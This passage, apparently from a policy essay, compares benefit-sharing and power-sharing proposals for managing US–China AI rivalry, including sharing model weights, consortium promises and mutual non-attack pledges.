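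Dividends do not protect a country from weapons that AI might help its rival build, so policy researchers distinguish benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives another country money, medicines or supervised use of a model without much changing the balance of power. Power-sharing shifts that balance, for example by handing over the model's weights or giving the other country a real say in how the host uses them. The two can overlap, because a country that received enough money could shift the balance by spending it on its armed forces.

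Non-voting shares would give a rival benefits that the host could freeze. Forethought's consortium would also promise well-behaved outsiders not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but the outsiders could not enforce that promise. Goldstein and Salib's proposal would give China power of its own, because it would have a copy of the model and the compute to run it. This better addresses the fear of domination, but it requires America to give up any hope of a decisive lead. Goldstein and Salib think a race is so dangerous that both countries should accept equality. A government that expects to win would have the most to share and is unlikely to agree.

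Mazarr suggests a less ambitious way to reduce the fear. America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and America would disperse, hide and harden its own systems in case the promise failed. If China did the same, neither side would need to own anything in the other's country.
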